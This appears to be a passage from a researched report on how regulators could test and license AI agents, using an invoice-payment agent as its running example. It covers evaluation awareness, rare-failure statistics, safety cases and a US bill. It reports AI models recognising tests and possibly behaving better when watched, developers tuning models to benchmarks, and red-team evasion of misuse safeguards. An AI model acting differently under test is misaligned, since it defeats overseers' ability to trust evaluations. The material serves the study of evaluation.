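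Even with 100 independent comparisons, a win rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and showing the same 50 pairs twice gives less information than 100 independent comparisons would. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes ten sessions with misconduct among its 30 real ones. If all the real sessions had been blameless, the judge could have recognised a test from the agent's misconduct alone. The paper also compares records of matched length, because the judge might otherwise have relied on length alone.

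A good score shows that this judge could not tell the testbed from real use, but the system under test may be more observant than the judge. It would therefore be sensible to use the system itself as one of the judges, as Souly and Kirk's team did. Two records can also look alike to a judge even though the system behaved differently in the testbed and in real use.

### Inspection, surprise and comparison with use

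Inspecting a model's internal states can reveal test awareness that doesn't appear in its output. This requires more access than most agreements clearly provide, and the tools are still rough. Heidari and colleagues found that their classifier worked at some layers but did worse than chance at others, and that one model returned empty answers when they strongly altered its internal states. An authority could use such evidence as a reason to examine a good result more closely, but refusing a licence on that evidence alone would be hard to defend.

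Unannounced tests are an old remedy for products that can detect testing. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it was adding checks for such software to its own testing, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). Its officials declined to say what the checks were. A licensing authority could similarly buy the invoice agent through an ordinary company's account and mix forged requests with real ones, giving the developer no chance to prepare. The forged requests would still have to be convincing, because surprise doesn't change what the agent receives. The authority can also only do this once the product is on sale or in a trial at volunteer companies.

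The best check is to compare the test with monitored use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars and Hsu and Arnesen did with programming sessions. Some of this comparison can happen before release. *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* reports that two measures of that model's awareness pointed in opposite directions, and that Anthropic relied on a pilot among its own staff as a safeguard. But a developer's staff are not typical customers, and monitoring finds only misconduct that somebody can recognise. A comparison after release may also come late. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for about six years before anyone outside the company published the road measurements.

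Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A government certifier would also need the freedom to withhold a judgment when its tests are unreliable, even with a deadline approaching.

### When awareness matters less

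A system can know it is being tested without behaving differently. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and allows it to say when it thinks it is. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much more awareness of being tested than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects".

That is a reasonable finding about one model, but it has to be established again for the next one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for not doing this. In 43 per cent of that model's audits, a judge linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the report does not state whether awareness made those choices better or worse,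 or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

Awareness of being tested matters least when a system succeeds in a capability test, because the success shows that it has the ability whether or not it recognised the test. Such awareness is one more reason to distrust a failure, since a system that recognised the test might not have done its best. In the invoice agent's routine work, such as matching invoices to orders, suspecting a test could make the agent more careful but is unlikely to change much else.

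### Developers who tune a product to the test

Volkswagen's case was mainly about a manufacturer's conduct, and a developer can tune a product to an official test even if the product cannot detect the test. Much of this tuning is legal. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that new European cars used about 9 per cent more fuel on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 42 per cent more in 2015. Deliberate test detection explains little of this gap, which grew mainly because manufacturers learned how to improve their test results and how much latitude the procedure allowed.

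AI had its own case in April 2025, when Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. It came second. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and the different version that developers could download ranked around thirtieth when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

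An authority can deal with a substituted version by checking that the tested system is the one on sale. Tuning the real product to the test is harder to deal with, because some of that tuning is what the authority wants. Customers benefit if a developer learns that the test includes forged changes of bank details and trains its agent to confirm changes by telephoning the supplier, but not if the agent only learns the style of the test's forgeries. Hidden test data and fresh forgeries help to distinguish the two kinds of tuning, as would a rule that developers disclose which official tests, or imitations of them, they used in training.

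US law prohibits defeat devices and requires car manufacturers to disclose software that reduces the effect of emission controls. A similar ban for AI would cover a developer that deliberately programmed its product to behave better in official tests. It would be much harder to apply to a model that had learned to do this in training, because investigators would find no line of code responsible and perhaps nobody who had intended it. A law could instead make the developer responsible for any large gap between the model's behavior in tests and in use, whatever the cause.

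## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even if the invoice agent behaves in the mock company exactly as it does at its customers' companies, testers can only rule out failures common enough to turn up in the number of runs they can carry out. A good agent may seldom make a serious mistake, but it would have many chances to make one if several thousand companies used it.

### What a clean record shows

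Suppose the agent has the same probability p of misdirecting a payment in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

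p ≈ 3/n.

An agent that refuses all 200 forged requests in a mock wholesaler may therefore still pay up to 1.5 per cent of such requests. After 30,000 clean runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, it could misdirect up to 1,000 payments a day. The table assumes a price of $1 per run.

| Highest failure rate after a clean record | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1 a run | Failures still possible per day |
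|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $30 million | 1 |

The tests in the last row would cost three times the annual allocation of the US testing centre. But software tests can run in parallel. If a run takes five minutes and the authority can operate 1,000 copies at once, 3 million runs take about ten days. A well-funded agency could therefore establish a limit of 1 in a million for short office tasks, but not for long tasks. The median cost of a run on the Zero Energy cyber range with GPT-6.2 Astra is $168, so 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

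One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two failures to about 6.3/n. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 after one failure, the testers would need about 47,000 runs. They should fix the number of runs and the permitted failures beforehand, because a team that keeps adding runs until the limit looks low enough has less than 95 per cent confidence in it.

### Why real campaigns prove less

The formula assumes independent runs, but testers often reuse their material. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 forged letters, each sent 100 times. If the agent tends to treat a given letter the same way every time, the repeats add little. A rough formula from survey statistics puts the effective number of runs at

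n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If the agent always treats a letter the same way, they are worth 300, and the limit is 1 in 100. New letters are usually worth more than further repeats.

The limit also applies only to the mix of cases the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in real operation, and that testers cannot use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Singh and colleagues add that when sampling records are missing, testers cannot assess uncertainty statistically.

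Testers also can't try every case. If suppliers' letters vary in ten respects, with five possibilities for each, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and 30,000 runs cover at most 0.3 per cent of them. This matters little if the testers drew their cases at random from real correspondence, because common combinations will appear often. But if a scenario writer chose the cases, nobody knows what share of real use the untested combinations represent.

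Scoring errors weaken the result too. If the scoring program detects only half of all misdirected payments, 30,000 runs with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 2 in 10,000. If the agent recognises the test and behaves better because of it, even 3 million runs without a failure may be weak evidence of how it behaves when customers use it.

Fraudsters don't choose their letters at random. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the letters a fraudster might write would deceive the agent. If he sends 10,000 different letters to companies that use the agent, he has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, which he can then send to all the other companies. The authority's estimate for randomly chosen letters would still be correct, but the agent could make thousands of fraudulent payments within a day.

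Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs restarts from zero whenever the developer changes the agent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they wrote their paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test of ordinary length can confirm that a system meets the requirement.

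They also calculated what an observer who starts with no opinion should expect after a failure-free period t₀. The probability that the software runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. So after 30,000 tasks without a failure, the invoice agent has an even chance of failing within the next 30,000. Its customers would run that many in under five minutes.

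An observer with earlier evidence may be more optimistic, but that evidence has to be very strong. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must already believe, before testing starts, that the median is a million hours. A developer's good record gives only limited assurance. If n earlier products all met the requirement and the observer began with no opinion, the expected probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose five earlier agents all met the requirement, that is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

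Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because common faults show up first and testers remove them, leaving the rarer ones. In the testing of one command-and-control system, total running time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

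*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. They called this a theoretical lower bound, because real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable injury rate.

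Road data now support both parts of the argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. By its own figures, they were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. In Waymo's data up to March, covering 220.6 million miles, that works out at about 3 of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

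The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, so even a record without any deaths would barely show that the cars were safer than average. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) made the same point earlier about a smaller set of Waymo's data.

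The comparison with human drivers also has limits. Waymo's methods have passed peer review, and it matches the human figures to the areas where its cars drive. But it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, and it leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

These miles came from a service already carrying passengers, so a regulator could not have had them before deciding whether to allow the service. Researchers can calculate a crash rate only if they know how far the cars drove. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), this limits such studies to operators that publish their mileage. An authority that collected complaints about the invoice agent would similarly need to know how many tasks the agent had handled.

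### Testing likely failures more often

Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on cases where they expect failures, then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. If case x occurs with probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio gives less weight to failures in cases that the test includes unusually often.

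Suppose 1 task in 1,000 involves a convincing forgery, and the agent pays 1 per cent of those. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the testers would see about ten forgeries and probably no failures. If they include a forgery in half of the runs, they can expect 50 failures in those 5,000. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated overall rate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

That estimate is accurate only if nearly all failures involve forgeries. Even if the other 5,000 runs had no failures, by the zero-failure formula the failure rate on ordinary tasks could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the estimate. The testers need some other reason to believe that ordinary tasks are safe, such as a check in the accounting program that blocks payments to accounts not already on file.

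Testers can apply the same method to a model's output by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighting each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a benchmark of harmful requests and found that estimates from 1,000 such samples mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. A tenfold reduction would help, but testers would still need 300,000 runs where the table lists 3 million.

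The main danger, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the altered model almost never fails in some way that the original model does. That kind of failure will then seldom appear in the sample, and when it does, its weight can be enormous, so the estimate becomes very unstable or collapses. Drawing from several altered models may help, provided that at least one of them fails in that way.

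Other methods continue runs that have already started to go wrong. For example, the invoice agent might have to accept a forged letter, skip the telephone call and then override a warning before it loses any money. If it makes each mistake in 1 of every 100 runs that reach that stage, it makes all three in 1 run in a million. Testers can save the runs in which it accepts the letter, continue each one many times from that point, and do the same at the next stage. About 1,000 attempts at each stage would give a rough estimate, whereas testing with complete runs would take millions. This works only if testers can restore the mock company's exact state, and it misses failures that bypass the expected stages.

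*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses stages of this kind, set by a score, to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some of its results are for a model with only one layer, which is much simpler than a commercial agent. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but regularly move effort to unfinished responses that look likely, based on the model's internal states, to end in failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks with both small and large models. An authority with only query access could not use their method, and would also lack the token probabilities needed to weight a model's responses.

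### Searching and extrapolating

An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next test. If the agent hesitates over one forged letter, the tester, or a model doing the tester's job, writes more like it. This is an efficient way to find faults to repair, but the share of attacks that succeed does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and miss others because it explored the wrong kind of input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adds that, for the rarest events, a method that searches for triggering inputs often finds none and then gives an estimate of zero.

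Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead extrapolate from the worst cases observed. They measure the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the model refused the first time. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities. On suitable scales, the highest probability rises predictably with the number of queries.

For the invoice agent, suppose the worst of 100 forged letters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10^−4), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10^−3). Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of letters shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter. The worst of 10,000 letters would succeed with probability 10^−2.25, and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10^−1.69, about 1 in 50. The agent's customers might receive a letter that fools it quite regularly, even though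 no letter in the test did.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast how likely a model was to comply with the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of settings, this fell to 72 per cent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

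They also tested 100,000 system prompts, which matters for a product whose customers write their own instructions. From samples in which no prompt had made the model prefer a misaligned answer, they forecast the fraction of prompts that would. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing real work.

The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. They also based each forecast on only ten queries, so another sample could give a rather different line. An authority could use such a forecast to decide where to test further, but a 50-fold error could easily put an agent on the wrong side of a legal limit.

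### One failure and a thousand passes

A single failure can be enough to reject a developer's claim. Suppose the developer says that the agent misdirects 1 payment in a million, and testers see one misdirected payment in their first 1,000 ordinary runs. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing a failure that early would be about 0.1 per cent. The claim is almost certainly false, unless a fault in the mock company caused the failure.

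A thousand passes would have done little to support the same claim. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 runs, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.9 per cent chance, so passing hardly distinguishes them. Yet the first agent would misdirect 1,000 payments a day, while the second would misdirect ten. A thousand passes can rule out failures more common than about 1 in 300, which may be enough for a mistake that is easy to correct, such as sending a supplier the same reminder twice.

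A failure found by a long adaptive search is weaker evidence about the overall rate, but its cause may still be informative. The authority might find in the logs that the agent accepts a change of bank details whenever the sender includes an old invoice number. It could then count how many forgeries in volunteer companies' records include one, and test the agent on those letters. If 1 task in 2,000 involves such a forgery and the agent pays a tenth of them, this fault alone causes 1 misdirected payment in 20,000 tasks, or 500 a day.

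## From a test result to a claim about deployment

Suppose the invoice agent refused all 3,000 forged requests it received in the mock wholesaler. The zero-failure formula implies that it would pay at most about 1 in 1,000 such requests there. Its developer wants to sell it to companies with other suppliers, other accounting programs and real money in the bank. Whether the result supports allowing the sale depends on facts the test did not measure, and the authority should write them down before it decides.

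These facts fall under Singh and colleagues' six kinds of assumption, described earlier. Each kind can fail in its own way, so stating the assumptions gives critics specific claims to challenge.

| Assumption | What the authority takes for granted | A discovery that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The simulated bank and suppliers behave like real ones wherever it matters. | Real banks hold large transfers overnight, and the agent then sends them twice. |
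| Coverage | The scenarios include the kinds of case that customers will meet. | Fraudsters telephone first, and no scenario included a call. |
| Observability | The records contain whatever reviewers need to judge the conduct. | The log lists payments but not changes to supplier records. |
| Containment | Any harm during the test stays within known bounds. | A test e-mail reaches a real supplier. |
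| Transfer | There is evidence for extending the result to the companies that will buy the agent. | The agent makes more mistakes in another accounting program. |
| Governance | The right people review the full record before the decision. | The reviewers received a summary that left out the failed runs. |

### The weakest necessary support

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on fifteen points, including record-keeping, reproducibility, containment, attack testing and transfer to the real setting. They use words for the grades because numbers would suggest more precision than the evidence usually has. Strong evidence consists of documented measurements that outsiders can review. Moderate evidence is documented and plausible, but its validation is incomplete. Weak evidence is partial or comes from a proxy. Absent means the necessary evidence does not exist. If the public record is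 too thin to tell, the grade is Unclear, which counts as Absent in a licensing decision.

For a claim D about deployment, the authority identifies the set Rel(D), the points on which a failure would be enough to invalidate the argument. If e(d) is the grade on point d, the claim can receive at most the grade

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

Suppose the invoice agent's test is graded Strong for records and reproducibility, Moderate for supplier behaviour and attack testing, and Weak for evidence of transfer, because the testers used only one accounting program. The claim that the agent is safe for companies in general is then Weak, since a claim takes the lowest grade among its points. A trial in two other programs might raise the grade. The rule is useful mainly because it shows which measurement to make next. If two points share the lowest grade, both have to improve before the claim's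 grade can rise.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to a claim that an agent is safe to use with real accounts. The agent has done well in WebArena, the set of working websites described earlier, and ToolSandbox, a test environment in which software tools remember what the agent has done. With a fixed version of the tasks and complete records, observability and reproducibility can both be Strong. No evidence shows that permission controls would confine an agent with authority over a real account, so containment is Absent. If the tests also left out hidden malicious instructions and actions that nobody can undo, attack testing and the transfer of consequences are Weak. Physical damage is excluded because the claim covers only software. The lowest grade is Absent, so the test supports no claim about real accounts.

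The result would be the same even if the agent had completed every task. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the permissions it had in the test. Singh and colleagues graded a description of a set-up and ran no new experiment, so the case illustrates the reasoning and is not a finding about any product.

A developer can also change the system so that the claim depends on fewer assumptions. Suppose a separate program sits between the invoice agent and the bank and blocks every payment to an account that is not on file. The authority can then consider the claim that no payment reaches an unapproved account, which doesn't depend on how well the agent recognises forgeries. It needs evidence that the blocking program checks every payment and acts before the money leaves, and that the agent cannot switch it off. If the agent can edit the list of approved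 accounts, the claim depends on the agent's judgement again. In the framework, such a safeguard doesn't raise any grade automatically and needs its own evidence.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. The grades are an ordering, so the result is neither a probability that the system is safe nor a lower bound on its reliability. Even if every grade is Strong, the evidence may not be sufficient, because parts that work separately can fail together. Choosing the relevant points also requires judgement. Singh and colleagues want reviewers to derive the points from the hazard, and forbid them to drop one because its grade is inconvenient. But one honest reviewer could still grade the transfer evidence Moderate and another grade it Weak, and under a minimum rule that disagreement alone can decide the outcome.

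### What a pass rate hides

A simpler rule is based on the share of tests that a system passes. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose such a gate for business software. An agent is Approved if it passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios and Rejected if it passes less than 80 per cent. Anything in between is Conditional, and a person has to review the agent before it goes into use. Tuan and Sanyal designed the gate for a platform developed by a company that Tuan founded.

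Suppose the authority gives two invoice agents the same 1,000 cases, of which 950 are ordinary invoices and 50 are forged changes of bank details. The first agent handles every ordinary invoice correctly but pays all 50 forgeries. It scores 95 per cent and passes the gate. The second refuses every forgery but asks the clerk an unnecessary question about 60 ordinary invoices. It scores 94 per cent and has to wait for a review. If the testers had included 100 forgeries among the 1,000 cases, the first agent would have scored 90 per cent without behaving any differently.

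Tuan and Sanyal give a real example of errors that deserve more weight than others. At a Vietnamese bank, they ran an agent that screened new customers for money laundering, without letting it make the decisions. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A pass rate would give each miss the same weight as a badly worded summary, although the bank is legally liable for the misses.

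The pass rate also depends on what the tests cover. Tuan and Sanyal had language models write scenarios from a formal description of an industry's terms and rules. With their main model, the scenarios covered an average of 48.3 per cent of 125 legal requirements, well short of the 95 per cent they propose as a condition for a certificate. An agent could pass every scenario in such a suite without being tested on about half of those requirements.

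The proposal describes its thresholds of 95 and 80 per cent as illustrative, and they have not been calibrated against accidents in real use. No agent in the pilot reached 95 per cent. The proposed certificate is more useful to a certifier. It lists the actions the agent may take, applies to one exact version of the code, model and rules, and expires. An authority could keep these features and set a separate limit for each hazard, so that good work on ordinary invoices could not make up for paying forged ones.

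### How likely a system is to be unsafe after it passes

Even a well-designed test will let some unsafe systems through. How many of the systems that pass are unsafe depends on three numbers: the share u of submitted systems that are unsafe, the share c of unsafe systems that the test catches, and the share f of safe systems that it wrongly fails. By Bayes' rule,

P(unsafe | pass) = u(1 − c) / [u(1 − c) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

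In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 submitted systems are unsafe. The test catches 80 per cent of those, so 40 pass. It wrongly fails 5 per cent of the 800 safe systems, so 760 pass. In total, 800 systems pass, of which 40, or 5 per cent, are unsafe. If the test catches only 40 per cent of unsafe systems, 120 of them pass, and the unsafe share of passing systems rises to 120 in 880, or about 14 per cent. The authority learns little from a pass on this weaker test, because 20 per cent of all submitted systems are unsafe.

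| Submitted systems that are unsafe | Unsafe after a pass, if the test catches 80% | Unsafe after a pass, if the test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 17% | 39% |

The authority would have trouble finding the real numbers. It could estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in an agent and counting how many the test finds. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults, such as a wrong legal threshold. Scenarios from their own method, run with their main model, exposed 40 per cent of them. Scenarios written from plain extracts of the same material exposed 57 per cent, although the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Planted faults are only a rough guide, since natural ones may be harder to find. If an unsafe agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the test's catch rate for it could be close to zero.

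The share of unsafe submissions is even harder to estimate, and the certification rule may change it. A strict test may discourage careless developers from applying, while unrestricted resubmission encourages them. If each attempt has an independent 80 per cent chance of catching an unsafe agent, a developer who submits it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting it through at least once.

A second test helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If 20 per cent of submissions are unsafe and two independent tests each catch 80 per cent of those, 1.1 per cent of the systems that pass both would be unsafe. If both tests used the same simulated suppliers and the same judge, they would tend to miss the same agents, and the figure would stay close to 5 per cent. This calculation can't replace the weakest-link rule, because it requires the catch rate for systems that are unsafe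 at real companies, which the authority doesn't know if its evidence of transfer is Weak.

### Safety cases

An authority can also ask what happens when a faulty agent passes the tests. A safety case is a reasoned explanation, with evidence for each step, of why a system should be acceptably safe in a particular use. It combines test results with safeguards, monitoring and limits on use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the method came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

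Suppose testers missed the invoice agent's fault from the last section, which misdirects 500 payments a day across all customers. If each payment can be as large as €10,000, customers could lose up to €5 million a day. They could lose €150 million if they found the fault through monthly bank reconciliations. If monitoring detects the fault and the developer stops every copy within two days, the maximum loss is €10 million. A lower payment limit would reduce that further. The safety case therefore needs test results and evidence that the monitoring works and the developer can stop the agent.

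*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) is the most complete published example for a language model. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, would give real help to a novice planning large-scale harm. The developer can't argue that the model can't give this help, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T.

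A red team first tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours each member needs. When the system would normally ban a member, it notifies them but lets them continue, so that the search for weaknesses isn't interrupted. It then adds to their recorded time the hours they would have needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

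The developer then estimates how many people would try to cause the harm, how long they would persist and how often they would succeed, first without the model and then with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 novices try each year, and that one would succeed without the model and ten with an unprotected model. If the safeguards take so much work to evade that 900 give up on the model and use other means, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.01 + 900 × 0.001 = 1.9. The protected model adds 0.9 successes a year, compared with nine for the unprotected one.

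Testing continues after release, because attackers share new methods. The developer forecasts the risk a month ahead and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing it rise towards T. If the forecast is accurate and the developer keeps its promise, the risk stays below T. Clymer and colleagues chose a month arbitrarily, and a real developer would have to show how fast it can act.

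The argument depends on many other assumptions. The requests must resemble those of real attackers, the red team must be more capable than the average novice, and the safeguards in the test must be no better than those in use. The model must also behave in the test as it does in deployment, and a developer would need most of the evidence on realism and test awareness discussed above to support that assumption. Several inputs to the risk estimate are expert judgements, and expert judgements were poor in the biology trial described earlier. Clymer and colleagues offer a method for a hypothetical developer, and nobody has shown that its estimates match actual harm.

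Specialists in older industries think AI developers have borrowed only part of the safety case method. Feakins and colleagues object that most developers start the safety case when the model is finished, then argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test their products too, but their safety argument also covers the design decisions that made a crash less likely. In one published AI safety case, Feakins and colleagues found test evidence offered as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of new cyberattacks. No argument connected the two, so a reader can't tell why the tests would have revealed the risk.

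They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, fears that safety cases distort people's judgement and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. That is good practice, but the developer still has a commercial interest in the conclusion. An authority that received a safety case for the invoice agent should probably have a separate team attack it, starting with the assumptions that have the least evidence.

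OpenAI has begun to use safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before developers continue training a leading model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves to customers. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring. These measures at least cover the earlier stages that Feakins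 and colleagues found missing, although the company reviews its own work.

### Whether a model can be safe on its own

A safety case concerns a particular use in a particular setting. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, the question of whether an AI model is safe makes sense only when the use and setting are specified. Their main example is a fraudulent e-mail that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. Many honest office e-mails read the same way. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the text has no access to, so the model could avoid writing such messages only by refusing to write e-mails.

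Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in mail filters. They argue that any model can be misused, so testers should measure how much a model adds to the risk from existing tools rather than whether misuse is possible. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to estimate this added risk for one kind of harm.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and hidden malicious instructions. It also exempts material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. But its central point still applies to the invoice agent. The same model may be acceptable behind a program that blocks payments to unknown accounts and dangerous without it, so a test of the model alone can't justify a licence to make payments.

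*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of safety case. An inability case relies on the model's lack of a dangerous capability. Once the model has that capability, the developer needs a control case, which relies on measures to prevent misuse. If a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack even with good tools, skilled instructions and plenty of computing power, an authority can largely set that danger aside without studying every customer, at least until someone builds better tools.

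If testers show that a model has a dangerous capability, however, the model has it no matter who buys it. The prototype mostly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face had no customers when the attack happened. The setting mattered there too, as Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, because the agents ran without filters and many had impossible tasks. But the model's ability alone was a good reason to contain it more carefully.

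The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to warn early about what attackers could do with new models. Such a warning can justify precautions before anyone has proposed a use for the model. If the model behind the invoice agent can break into bank networks, an authority has reason to demand secure storage of its weights and filters on hacking requests straight away.

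## What a licence based on such tests could look like

No US agency can yet require such precautions as a condition of release. Several bills in Congress would change this. One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give legal force to a government testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 2938 in September 2025.

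### A test with no pass mark

The bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme of standardised, classified tests. Testers would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure or the deception of its operators.

The programme covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations C needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens D:

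C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with a trillion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by law.

A developer's duties begin when it takes steps to start a training run. It must take part in the programme and hand over whatever the secretary requests, which may include the code, the training data and the weights. No developer may deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and publishing the weights counts as deployment. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $14 million a day, so it might treat the minimum fine as a business expense.

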